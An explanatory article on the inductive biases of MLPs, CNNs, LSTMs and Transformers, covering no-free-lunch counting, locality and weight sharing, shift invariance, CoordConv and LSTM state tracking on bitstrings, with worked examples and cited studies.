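# Inductive biases of CNNs, LSTMs and Transformers on images, bitstrings and grids

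## Inductive bias, and what it means for one to match a task

In machine learning, a program learns a rule from examples, but more than one rule almost always fits them. Inductive bias is anything other than the training data that leads the program to choose one rule over others that fit the data equally well. Many learning programs today are neural networks, functions with a large number of adjustable values, called weights, that are set during training. A network's architecture is the fixed plan of which inputs each weight multiplies and where the results go next. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) slide one small filter over a grid, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) read a sequence one symbol at a time, and Transformers let every position in the input use information from every other position. Even before training, each architecture makes some rules easier to learn than others.

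The usual definition comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Gordon and Desjardins broadened it in 1995. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also defines the term broadly, as the factors other than the data that influence the solutions a network finds. Under this definition, the sources of bias include the architecture, the training algorithm, the format of the data and the network's initial weights.

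### Sixteen objects

Bencomo and colleagues use a small task in which each object has four two-valued features: red or blue, square or triangular, big or small, and striped or solid. That makes 2^4 = 16 objects. A labelling marks each object yes or no, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible labellings. One of them marks yes on exactly the objects that are red and big. Most of the others are arbitrary and have no such short description.

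Suppose a learner sees ten of the objects with their labels. Each of the other six could still be labelled yes or no, which leaves 2^6 = 64 labellings that agree with the ten it has seen. Each unseen object is labelled yes in 32 of these and no in the other 32, so the data alone give no reason to prefer either answer.

Two of the 64 rules might be "red and big" and "red and big, unless it is a striped triangle". They differ only on the big red striped triangle, and if that object is among the six unseen ones, both rules fit the ten labels equally well. Most people would choose the shorter rule, and that preference is an inductive bias.

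A stronger bias can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs. Suppose a learner considers only rules of the form "this feature and that feature", where each of the four features must have one value, must have the other, or is ignored. There are 3^4 = 81 such rules. If a big red solid square and a big red striped triangle are both labelled yes, the rule must ignore shape and pattern, because the two objects differ in both. Adding one big blue object and one small red object, both labelled no, leaves only "red and big". These four well-chosen labels identify the rule, which ten labels could not do without the restriction. But if the true rule is "red or big", the learner will never find it, even with all sixteen labels, because that rule is not among the 81.

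Most biases are softer than that, and people often describe them as a prior over functions, which assigns a probability to every possible labelling before any data arrive. Learning then means removing the labellings that contradict the data and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. If a learner has no preferences, all 65,536 labellings start out equally likely. After it sees ten labels, the 64 remaining labellings are still equally likely, so it has learned nothing about the unseen objects, each of which still has even odds of either label.

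### No free lunch

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the general form of this count. For a function from n inputs to k possible outputs, m observed values leave k^(n−m) functions that fit, and at every unobserved input, equally many of these functions give each of the k outputs. This count leads quickly to the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a well-known version for error on cases outside the training set. Loosely, for any two learning algorithms, each does better than the other on the same number of target functions. This holds even when one algorithm picks its method by cross-validation (testing candidates on held-out data) and the other picks the candidate that tested worst.

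Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience with earlier problems cannot supply the missing bias. A series of problems is itself one longer function with some values revealed, so the same counting argument applies. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature computes a fixed function and dies if it gets the day's test wrong. If the starting population is spread evenly over all functions, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

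Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that Wolpert's theorem gives people who train networks on real data very little reason to worry. The theorem averages over all functions equally, and almost all functions are patternless. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. By a standard bound, at most one bitstring in 1,024 has a program eleven or more bits shorter than itself. Real datasets compress far more than that. So the problems people care about are a tiny, highly structured fraction of all possible problems, and a learner that favours simple rules can do well on many of them at once.

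In one experiment, they took tables of data from fields such as click prediction and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a small CNN on the images. The distance between pixels in these images had no meaning, yet the CNN predicted the labels well. A general preference for simplicity evidently helps a network somewhat even when its specific assumptions are wrong. The experiment does not show how much a better-suited architecture would have improved the predictions.

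On some tasks, a well-matched inductive bias makes learning much faster. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed non-linear functions inside a Transformer with ones tuned to a single task, then retrained the weights from scratch. The tuned versions learned four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic two to three times faster than the standard Transformer. When moved to a different algorithmic task, they lost most of this benefit, and many did worse than the standard Transformer.

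Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. The advice to prefer simple rules therefore does not pick out a learner until somebody specifies what counts as simple, and choosing an architecture is one way to do that.

### The multilayer perceptron, and training from random weights

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the natural baseline because it has no built-in assumption about space or order. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before. A layer computes h = φ(Wx + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants and φ is a fixed non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) describes the bias of such a layer as very weak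 because any input can interact with any other and no two connections share a weight.

An MLP takes an image as one flat list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels becomes 3,072 numbers, so a first layer of 64 units has 196,608 weights, each tied to one pixel position. Weights trained to detect triangles in the top left corner don't help detect them in the bottom right. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way doesn't change the average performance of an MLP trained from scratch. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) call this property variable symmetry in *Beyond Statistical Learning*.

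Training starts from randomly drawn weights (random initialization), which contain no information about the task. A loss function L measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. Gradient descent then repeatedly changes all the weights θ by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size. Different initial weights can lead to different rules that all fit the training data.

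Even an MLP has an inductive bias, which Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used seven yes/no features, which give 128 possible inputs and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible labellings of those inputs. They drew random weights for a ten-layer MLP a hundred million times and recorded which labelling the untrained network computed each time. Labellings with short descriptions came up far more often than the rest. These frequencies estimate the network's prior over functions.

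They then trained on 64 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2^64 labellings of the full set that fit the training data. A learner that picked one of these at random scored no better than chance on the other 64 inputs, but the MLP did much better on simple targets. When the researchers kept the architecture the same but drew the initial weights from a distribution eight times wider, the preference for simplicity weakened and accuracy on simple targets fell markedly. Both versions of the MLP did badly on very complex targets.

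A bias towards simple labellings has to be very strong to be useful. In the weakened network, the simplest labellings were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average one. But the number of labellings doubles with each added bit of complexity, so the complicated ones were still more likely in total.

### Structures a task can have

A preference for simplicity suits many tasks. The biases that distinguish CNNs, LSTMs and Transformers are narrower and concern how the parts of an input relate to each other.

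*Locality* is the assumption that nearby inputs should be combined first. For example, the pixels that make up an edge in a photograph lie side by side. The physical reason for this assumption, according to *Grid-to-Graph* (2021), is that nearby objects are more likely to interact or to carry information about each other.

Two more structures concern what happens when the input shifts. Write T for a shift, say three pixels to the right, and Tx for the shifted input. A rule f has *translation invariance* if f(Tx) = f(x), so the output stays the same. "Is there a triangle in this picture?" is an example. A rule f has *translation equivariance* if f(Tx) = T f(x), so the output shifts by the same amount. "Mark every pixel that belongs to the triangle" is an example, since the marks have to move with the triangle. In practice, both equations hold only approximately, because a triangle can slide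 off the edge of the picture. Papers also use the two terms differently. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* uses "translation invariance" for the reuse of one rule at every place in the input, which *Grid-to-Graph* calls "translation equivariance".

*Order* matters when rearranging the same symbols changes the answer. As binary numbers, 011 is three and 110 is six. Parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even, is the same for both.

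*Absolute position* matters when a symbol's meaning depends on the slot it occupies. Bencomo and colleagues also write their sixteen objects as strings of four bits, with a fixed slot for each feature. Shifting the bits by one place describes a different object, so a rule that treats all positions alike is wrong for these strings. Shifting a picture of the same object sideways changes nothing that matters. The concept is the same in both cases, so whether an architecture matches a task depends partly on how the task is represented.

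### Representing a rule, finding it, and how many examples that takes

When a network gets a task wrong, three separate things may be at fault, and the literature sometimes runs them together.

There may be no setting of the weights that represents the rule, just as the learner with 81 rules could not represent "red or big". This is rarely the obstacle for MLPs, which can approximate practically any function with enough units. Or suitable weights may exist, but gradient descent from a random start may not find them. György and colleagues cite an example from Guy Van den Broeck, who set a Transformer's weights by hand so that it solved a logical reasoning problem perfectly, then showed that further training on the same problem could spoil the solution. Finally, training may be able to find suitable weights, but only with more examples than anyone has.

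The number of examples a model needs depends on the standard of success. The usual standard is average accuracy on test cases from the same source as the training data. György and colleagues argue that tasks with a definite rule call for a stricter standard, exact learning, which requires the right answer on every possible input. An exact solution is a set of weights that meets this standard.

Comparing two binary numbers shows that a network can reach high accuracy without learning the exact rule. Suppose the input is 20 bits, read as two ten-bit numbers, and the rule is "the left number is at least as large as the right". A single unit can represent this rule with weights of 512, 256 and so on down to 1 for the left number, the same weights with a minus sign for the right, and a check that the sum is not negative. The rule "the left number is strictly larger" gives a different answer only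 when the numbers are equal, which happens in 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. A network that learned this second rule instead of the first would still be correct on 99.9% of possible inputs.

The rules "at least as large" and "strictly larger" differ only when the two numbers are equal, so a network trained on random examples cannot tell them apart until it sees an equal pair. György and colleagues prove that with fewer than 512 examples, an MLP trained by gradient descent fails to learn the exact rule at least a quarter of the time. With 50-bit numbers, the threshold is 2^49, or about 560 trillion. The proof uses the fact that swapping the two numbers and flipping every label turns one rule into the other. An MLP has no built-in reason to treat the two versions differently, so it can only distinguish them from data. Low average error takes far fewer examples, since for rules of this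 type the number needed grows only a little faster than the number of bits.

The bound applies to randomly drawn examples, and a teacher who knows the rule can choose a much smaller set that is enough to learn it. György and colleagues prove that for any rule a single unit can compute on d bits, such a set needs at most 2d + 2 examples, or 42 in the case above. Their proof assumes a learner that always places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides, and they expect an MLP to do poorly with so few examples.

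### Measuring the match

Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, advise mathematicians to choose a network whose bias matches the structure of their data rather than the largest model available. Researchers use several empirical tests to check whether a bias matches.

The most direct measure of inductive bias is the number of examples a network needs to reach a given accuracy. Bencomo and colleagues call the amount of data needed a clear signature of inductive bias, and they vary the amount of data in the sixteen-object task by giving each network 5, 10 or 15 labelled objects.

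Another method is to fix the training budget and compare accuracy when it runs out. The same researchers stop their randomly initialized networks after set numbers of steps, from 1 to 200. Results from the short budgets are harder to interpret because all the architectures trained with the same step size, and one that lags after ten steps may only have needed larger steps. Teney and colleagues removed part of that doubt by tuning the step size of their baseline for each task before comparing speeds. They also looked at how much results varied from one random start to another, reasoning that wide variation means the data and the architecture together do not determine the rule.

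The hardest test uses inputs outside the training range. Good results inside the range are weak evidence of good results outside it, which *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) explains in terms of local and global regularity. Smoothness or symmetry relates each input to its neighbours, which is enough to fill the gaps between training examples. Far from the examples, rules that agreed everywhere in the training range can give different answers. Teney and colleagues trained Transformers to copy sequences of 2 to 10 symbols and tested them on sequences of 16 to 20, where the standard design failed completely. Howard and colleagues report a success with a graph network designed so that renumbering a graph's points cannot change its answer. After learning to classify graphs of seven and eight points, it could also classify graphs of nine.

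## Convolution: the same local filter at every place in a grid

A convolutional layer builds in two assumptions that an MLP lacks. The first, locality, is that each output depends only on a small neighbourhood of the input. The second, weight sharing, is that the layer applies the same small table of weights, called a filter, to every neighbourhood.

### One layer, worked by hand

Write x[i, j] for the number in row i and column j of the input. A layer with a 3×3 filter w computes

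y[i, j] = φ(b + Σ w[p, q] · x[i + p, j + q]),

where the sum runs over p and q from −1 to 1, b is a constant and φ is a fixed non-linear function, as in the MLP. Neither w nor b depends on i or j.

Suppose the input is a 5×5 picture that is dark on the left and bright on the right, and every row is 0 0 1 1 1. Let every row of a 3×3 filter be −1 0 1, let b be zero, and let φ replace negative numbers with zero. The filter fits in three places across the picture. In the leftmost place, each row under the filter is 0 0 1, which gives 1, and the three rows add up to 3. One step to the right, each row is 0 1 1, and the total is again 3. In the last place, each row is 1 1 1, so the −1 and the 1 cancel and the total is 0. Every row of the output is 3 3 0. The output is positive around the boundary between dark and bright and zero where the brightness is even.

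A layer usually has many filters, and each produces its own output grid, called a feature map. With c input channels (three for a colour picture) and c′ filters of k by k cells, the layer has c · c′ · k² weights.

A convolution needs far fewer weights than a fully connected layer, even on a small grid. For a 32×32 grid with one number per cell and an output of the same size, a fully connected layer joins each of the 1,024 inputs to each of the 1,024 outputs, which takes 1,048,576 weights. A locally connected layer, which has locality without weight sharing, gives each output cell its own 3×3 filter and takes 9,216 weights. A convolution uses the same 3×3 filter for every output cell, so it needs only nine weights. In both filter-based layers, a border of zeros around the input, called zero padding, lets the filter be centered on edge cells.

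Weight sharing also makes the layer translation equivariant. In one dimension, let (Tx)[i] = x[i − s] be the input shifted by s cells, and write w ∗ x for the weighted sums. Then

(w ∗ Tx)[i] = Σ w[p] · x[i + p − s]
= (w ∗ x)[i − s] = (T(w ∗ x))[i].

The second line requires w[p] to be the same at every i, so the argument fails for a locally connected network. The constant b and the function φ are the same at every cell, so they don't affect the argument. In the example above, moving the boundary one column to the right makes each input row 0 0 0 1 1 and each output row 0 3 3. Some grid rules have exactly this form, including Conway's Game of Life, where a cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours.

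### Pooling and the receptive field

Pooling layers shrink the grid. Max-pooling keeps the largest number in each block of, say, 2×2 cells, and average pooling keeps the mean. Many CNNs end with global average pooling, which averages each feature map over the whole grid. This turns equivariance into invariance, because shifting a feature map only rearranges the values being averaged. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) uses this to prove that a CNN that never skips cells and ends in global pooling gives the same output for a pattern and its shifted copy, provided nothing falls off the edge, even if the pattern is unlike anything in the training data.

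The receptive field of a cell is the part of the input that can affect it. After one layer of 3×3 filters, the field is 3 cells across. Each further layer adds one cell on either side, so L layers give a field 2L + 1 cells across, and it takes 16 layers to span a 32×32 grid. 2×2 pooling widens the field faster, because one step on the pooled grid covers two cells of the grid before it. Four 3×3 layers have a field 9 cells across without pooling, and 38 cells across with 2×2 pooling between them.

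### How many examples the assumptions save

A large enough MLP can copy any CNN by setting most of its weights to zero and repeating the rest. MLPs still do worse on images, and having too many weights does not explain why. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) trained both kinds of network at many sizes on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the CNNs were more accurate at every number of weights. Any proof that CNNs need fewer examples therefore has to take the training algorithm into account.

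*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) gives such a proof. The input is a list of d numbers drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and the label indicates which half of the list has the larger sum of squares. The number of training examples needed grows at least as fast as d² for an MLP trained by ordinary gradient descent from Gaussian random weights, but does not grow with d for a suitable two-layer CNN.

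The proof uses a rotation U of the vector of pixel values, rather than of the picture itself. U replaces each pixel value with a mixture of all of them while preserving lengths and angles, so a rotated photograph would generally look like noise. One copy of an MLP starts with first-layer weights W and trains on inputs x, while a second copy starts with WUᵀ and trains on the rotated inputs Ux. Since UᵀU is the identity, WUᵀUx = Wx, and both first layers produce the same numbers. The two copies then make the same errors, and gradient descent updates their weights in matching ways, so they still agree after every step. Gaussian random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, which makes WUᵀ as likely a starting point as W. On average, the MLP therefore learns the rotated data as well as the original, so it cannot benefit from the layout of the pixels.

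An MLP that learns this task from some number of examples could therefore learn every rotated version of it from the same number. Specifying a rotation in d dimensions takes d(d − 1)/2 numbers, and each label supplies at most one bit towards finding them, which is where the d² comes from. The argument does not apply to a CNN because rotating its weights would destroy the repeated local filter.

Li and colleagues also give a smaller example. Each input has a single non-zero number, either 1 or −1, in one of d places chosen at random, and the label is its sign. The rotation argument implies that an MLP's prediction can depend on a new input only through its inner products with the training inputs. If the non-zero number is in a place not seen in training, these are all zero, so the MLP can't distinguish 1 from −1. With fewer than d/2 examples this happens at least half the time, so the MLP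 is wrong on at least a quarter of new inputs. A network that applies one shared weight to every place and adds up the results can learn the rule from a single example.

The rotation argument fails for Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Shuffling the pixels still makes no difference to an MLP, and Li and colleagues get a weaker result from that. Their task is to tell whether the two white pixels in an otherwise dark row are adjacent or have one pixel between them. For a row of 1,024 pixels, an MLP needs more than 100 examples to bring its expected error down to a quarter. For a CNN, nine examples are enough to determine the rule with 99% probability, assuming that training finds weights that fit all the examples, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

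### Separating locality from weight sharing

Neither of Li and colleagues' results shows which of the two assumptions is responsible for the CNN's advantage. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz isolate locality with a task where the label of an n-bit string depends on only k neighbouring bits, with k around log n. They prove that gradient descent on a CNN can learn any such rule with network size and training time polynomial in n. An MLP of comparable size fails on some of these rules, such as the parity of the k bits.

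The MLP fails because its random starting weights treat every ordering of the bits alike, so the parity of k neighbouring bits is as hard for it as the parity of any k bits. For n = 1,024 and k = 10, there are about 3 × 10^23 ways to choose the bits. The resulting parities are all uncorrelated, and a single starting network cannot be noticeably correlated with more than a few of them. For a typical parity, the gradient at the start of training is therefore practically zero and cannot guide gradient descent. A CNN whose filters span ten bits only has to distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 local patterns. With enough random filters, each pattern matches at least one filter before training begins, and the output layer only has to learn which matches matter and where.

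This result concerns the amount of computation needed, not the number of examples. It also depends on knowing which bits are neighbours. Without that knowledge, the problem has no known polynomial-time algorithm, and searching over architectures does not help.

The proof does not use weight sharing, so it also holds for locally connected networks, as Malach and Shalev-Shwartz point out. They tested this on rows of handwritten digits, labelled by the parity of the three digits in the middle. The CNN and the locally connected network did well at every length, while the MLP fell to chance on rows of 19 digits. The locally connected network did better than the CNN. The three digits that mattered were always in the same place, so there was little reason to use the same filter elsewhere.

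In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) criticise the task of comparing two halves because real images usually contain a local object that can appear anywhere against an irrelevant background. Their inputs instead consist of k patches of d numbers each. A fixed pattern, multiplied by 1 or −1, appears in one randomly chosen patch, and Gaussian noise of variance σ² covers the whole input. The label is the sign of the pattern. The table gives the number of examples needed, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Its last column also leaves out σ², so it shows how the rates compare but does not predict actual counts.

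| Network | Locality | Weight sharing | Examples needed | For k = d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | no | no | at least σ²k²d | 8,000 |
| Locally connected | yes | no | between σ²kd and σ²k(k + d) | 400 to 800 |
| CNN | yes | yes | at most σ²(k + d) | 40 |

(The short statement of the lower bound for locally connected networks has k²d, but the proof and the abstract give kd.)

The lower bounds come from counting how many examples help with learning each patch. Out of m examples, only about m/k have the pattern in any given patch. By the rotation argument, an MLP must handle versions of the task in which the k possible positions of the pattern become k unrelated directions in kd dimensions. Finding one of these directions through the noise takes about σ²kd examples, so m/k must be at least that large, and m must be at least σ²k²d. A locally connected network has the patch boundaries built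 in, so it only has to find a direction in d dimensions for each patch, which reduces the total to σ²kd. A CNN uses the same filter on every patch, so every example helps it learn the same d numbers.

Lahoti and colleagues prove the upper bounds for a two-step version of gradient descent and a non-linear function that sets small values to zero, which suits the task of finding a signal in noise. In their experiments, with k and d set to 10 or 20, locally connected networks needed 10 to 20 times as many examples as CNNs to reach similar error, and MLPs needed even more. Weight sharing evidently helps when the same pattern can appear in different places, but it did not help when the relevant digits stayed in the middle.

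### Tasks that depend on coordinates

Some tasks violate the assumption behind weight sharing. In *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018) gave CNNs the seemingly trivial task of lighting up the pixel at a given pair of coordinates on a 64×64 canvas. They used 3,136 positions and held out a random fifth for testing. Nearly every test pixel had training pixels close by, yet the best CNN reached only 86% accuracy, with about 200,000 weights and more than an hour of training. When they instead held out a quarter of the canvas, accuracy in that quarter was almost zero.

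A shared filter gives the same output wherever its inputs are the same. To respond to a pair of coordinates in only one place, the network needs something that distinguishes that place from the others. Liu and colleagues' CoordConv adds two channels to the input for this purpose, one holding each cell's row number and the other its column number, both scaled from −1 to 1. It solved both versions of the task perfectly in 10 to 20 seconds with 7,500 weights.

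The reverse task, reading off the coordinates of a single white pixel, was also hard for CNNs. One CNN was accurate to within half a pixel on randomly held-out positions but failed completely on the held-out quarter. Another was off by about five pixels on the held-out quarter and did poorly on the random split. A CoordConv network with 900 weights did well on both splits.

CoordConv adds few weights to a layer. On the 32×32 grid above, a single 3×3 filter grows from 9 weights to 27, while a separate filter at every position would take 9,216. If training sets the weights on the coordinate channels to zero, the layer becomes an ordinary convolution, so the network can learn how much position matters. Agents that used CoordConv scored significantly higher on some Atari games and never significantly worse.

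### Position information from the border

Ordinary CNNs get some information about position from zero padding. A 3×3 filter of ones applied to an image of ones outputs 9 in the interior, 6 along the edges and 4 in the corners, because at the border part of the filter covers the padded zeros. Each further layer can carry this difference one cell further in.

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze the weights of two CNNs trained to classify photographs, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and trained a small extra layer to predict each pixel's left-to-right position from their feature maps. On photographs, the predictions had a correlation with the true position of 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152. When the same extra layer worked from the raw picture instead, the correlation was only 0.01. On an all-black picture, which contains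 no objects to hint at position, the correlations for the two frozen networks were still 0.75 and 0.99.

A larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), confirmed that zero padding causes CNNs to encode position and found that CNNs without padding do not encode it. This information can help on some tasks, for instance when birds tend to appear near the top of a picture, but it hurts on others. Because a padded CNN encodes position, it is not exactly equivariant, even if it never skips a cell.

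### Why a one-pixel shift can change the answer

Pooling disrupts equivariance more. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives the example of the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Max-pooling over pairs turns it into 0 1 0 1. Shifting the row by one cell first, with wraparound at the ends, changes the result to 1 1 1 1.

Max-pooling first takes the maximum of every neighbouring pair, including the pair that wraps around the end, which gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. This step is equivariant. It then keeps every second number, which is not equivariant because a shift by one cell changes which numbers are kept. Convolutions that move their filter two cells at a time have the same problem. Each such step doubles the shift needed for exact agreement. In InceptionResNetV2, a large CNN, the combined factor is 60, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible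 shifts.

They measured the effect on CNNs of the time, using photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. A shift of one pixel changed the top answer of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, for 6% to 29% of images, depending on which trained version they used and how they made the shift. The highest figure came from shrinking the photograph and placing it on a black background, which is unlike the training data. The more ordinary method of moving a crop changed 6% to 14% of answers. These networks had trained on randomly positioned crops, but that was not enough to make them invariant to shifts.

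Zhang reduced this problem by blurring the feature map slightly before discarding cells. Averaging each number with its neighbours, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, turns the two results in the example into 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, which are much closer together. In ResNet-50, blurring raised the rate at which answers agreed across shifts by up to 2.1 percentage points, and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Roughly doubling the number of layers raised agreement by only 0.6 points.

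Later methods made the invariance exact for shifts that wrap around. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) choose which cells to keep by their content instead of always keeping the same ones. In Zhang's example, the candidates are 0 1 0 1 and 1 1 1 1. The method keeps the set with the larger sum of squares, which is 1 1 1 1 whether or not the input has moved. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) extended invariance to shifts by a fraction of a pixel, which also required changing the non-linear functions. In *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) proved exact invariance for another way of shrinking the grid. Their networks gave the same answer after every tested shift on three sets of small images. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) report that Vision Transformers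 are even more sensitive to small shifts than standard CNNs. Their redesigned version kept the same answer about 99% of the time.

When a real camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side, so the picture does not wrap around. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested shifts of this kind. For about 14% of images, they found a one-pixel shift that changed ResNet-50's label. For ConvNeXt-L, a newer and larger CNN, the figure was about 6%.

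The networks' internal descriptions of the images were less stable than their labels. Shifman and Weiss checked whether a shift changed which of 1,300 other images in the same class had the most similar description. It did for about 40% of images with OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two large models trained on very large image collections. With a CNN guaranteed to be invariant to wrap-around shifts, the most similar image still changed about 11% of the time. Some of these changes are unavoidable, because the shift brings in a column of pixels with new information, which a proof about wrap-around shifts doesn't cover.

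Shifman and Weiss's own fix leaves the network unchanged but gives it only one crop of the picture, chosen by a fixed scoring rule. Two slightly shifted pictures usually contain the same top-scoring crop, in which case the network gets identical input. This cut the failures to below 5% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

### Connections across the whole picture

Locality hurts performance when the answer depends on parts of the input that are far apart. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz repeated their digit experiment with labels that depended on the first, middle and last digits of the row. The MLP did much better than the CNN and the locally connected network on short rows, but all three did poorly on long ones.

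Pathfinder is a visual test of the same weakness. Each picture shows two dots among several dashed curves, and the task is to decide whether a curve connects the dots. No small patch is enough to decide this, because a gap anywhere along the curve can change the answer from yes to no.

A wide receptive field is necessary here, but it may not be enough. Suppose for simplicity that the curves are solid lines that never touch. One way to solve the puzzle is to mark the first dot, repeatedly mark every curve cell next to a marked one, then check whether the second dot is marked. A 3×3 filter with a threshold can do each round of marking. It counts the marks in the neighbourhood, adds 9 if the centre cell is on a curve, and outputs a mark if the total is more than 9. Each layer extends the marks by one cell along the curve. Sixteen layers give a receptive field that spans a 32×32 grid, but a winding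 curve 100 cells long would take about 100 layers by this method. Those layers would all do the same thing, so a network that could apply one layer repeatedly would need only that layer's weights.

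## LSTMs: one update rule applied to each symbol in order

A recurrent neural network applies one layer repeatedly, as the curve-tracing puzzle required, but along a sequence instead of over a grid. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it after reading each symbol. The simple RNN computes this update as h_t = tanh(W[x_t, h_{t−1}] + b), where x_t is the symbol at step t written as a list of numbers, and h_{t−1} is the hidden state from the previous step. The brackets join the two lists end to end, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. W and b are the same at every step.

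Simple RNNs are hard to train on long sequences. Adjusting W requires computing how an error at the end depends on each earlier step. That influence passes through W and tanh once per step, so it tends to shrink or grow geometrically. If each step halves it, about 10^−30 of it remains after 100 steps, and gradient descent learns practically nothing about the early symbols. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997 to address this problem.

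### Inside the cell

An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from step to step. The rest of the network uses the hidden state h, and the cell state c serves as the LSTM's memory. The current standard version computes six quantities at each step.

| Part | Equation | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | f_t = σ(W_f[x_t, h_{t−1}] + b_f) | sets how much of each old cell value to keep |
| Input gate | i_t = σ(W_i[x_t, h_{t−1}] + b_i) | sets how much new content to write |
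| Candidate | g_t = tanh(W_g[x_t, h_{t−1}] + b_g) | proposes the new content |
| Output gate | o_t = σ(W_o[x_t, h_{t−1}] + b_o) | sets how much of the cell to reveal |
| Cell state | c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t | keeps some of the old and adds some of the new |
| Hidden state | h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t) | passes the revealed part on |

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so a gate can let through any fraction of a value, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The cell state is the important row because it can preserve the influence of an early symbol. When the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, a cell value doesn't change. Even when the forget gate is 0.99, about 37% of the early symbol's influence is left after 100 steps.

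These equations rest on two assumptions. The first is that the same update is right at every step. An LSTM therefore shares weights across time, as a CNN shares them across space, and the number of weights does not depend on the length of the input. An LSTM with 768 numbers per symbol and 768 in its state has about 4.7 million weights, whether it reads five symbols or five thousand.

The second assumption is that a state of fixed size can hold whatever matters about the past. Once the network has read a symbol, that symbol can affect later answers only through h and c, so if two different beginnings lead to the same state, the network treats them identically from then on. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) contrasts this with the Transformer, which keeps its whole history and often selects what is relevant only when it is needed, whereas a recurrent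 network has to select it as the information arrives.

### Parity and remainders, one bit at a time

For some tasks, it is easy to choose what to remember. Computing the parity of a bitstring requires only one bit, s, because nothing else about the bits already read can affect the answer. It starts at 0, for "even so far", and flips at every 1. For 1011, the values of s after each bit are 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the number of ones is odd.

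Division by 3 works in a similar way. Adding a bit b to the end of a binary number turns its value v into 2v + b, and the remainder of 2v + b depends only on b and the remainder of v. So the rule s ← (2s + b) mod 3, starting from s = 0, keeps the remainder up to date. For 13, written as 00001101:

| Bit read | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
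| Remainder s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Parity and remainders are both examples of state tracking, which means updating a summary of the input as each new symbol arrives. A finite automaton does this with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. The table for parity has four entries (two states times two bits), and the one for remainders has six. There are over a billion bitstrings of length 30, but a learner that applies the same update rule at every step only has to learn those four or six entries. Nothing in an MLP's architecture connects what it learns about the third bit with what it learns about the thirtieth.

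A single LSTM cell can compute the parity of a bitstring. Its value is −1 when the number of 1s so far is even and +1 when it is odd, and a start marker sets it to −1. For current bit b and previous output h, the weights can make the forget gate σ(10 − 20b), the input gate σ(20b − 10), the candidate tanh(−10h) and the output gate σ(10). If b is 0, the cell keeps its value. If b is 1, the cell replaces its value with the candidate, which has the opposite sign. On 1011 the cell goes from −1 to +1, +1, −1 and +1. The gates never quite reach 0 or 1, so a run of many thousands of 0s would gradually shrink the stored value toward 0, though each 1 restores its magnitude almost fully.

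Ordinary training can find such a rule. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks to report parity after every bit. With enough training, the networks abruptly began to answer correctly on sequences of any length. They attribute this to internal states merging, so that the network in effect builds a finite automaton.

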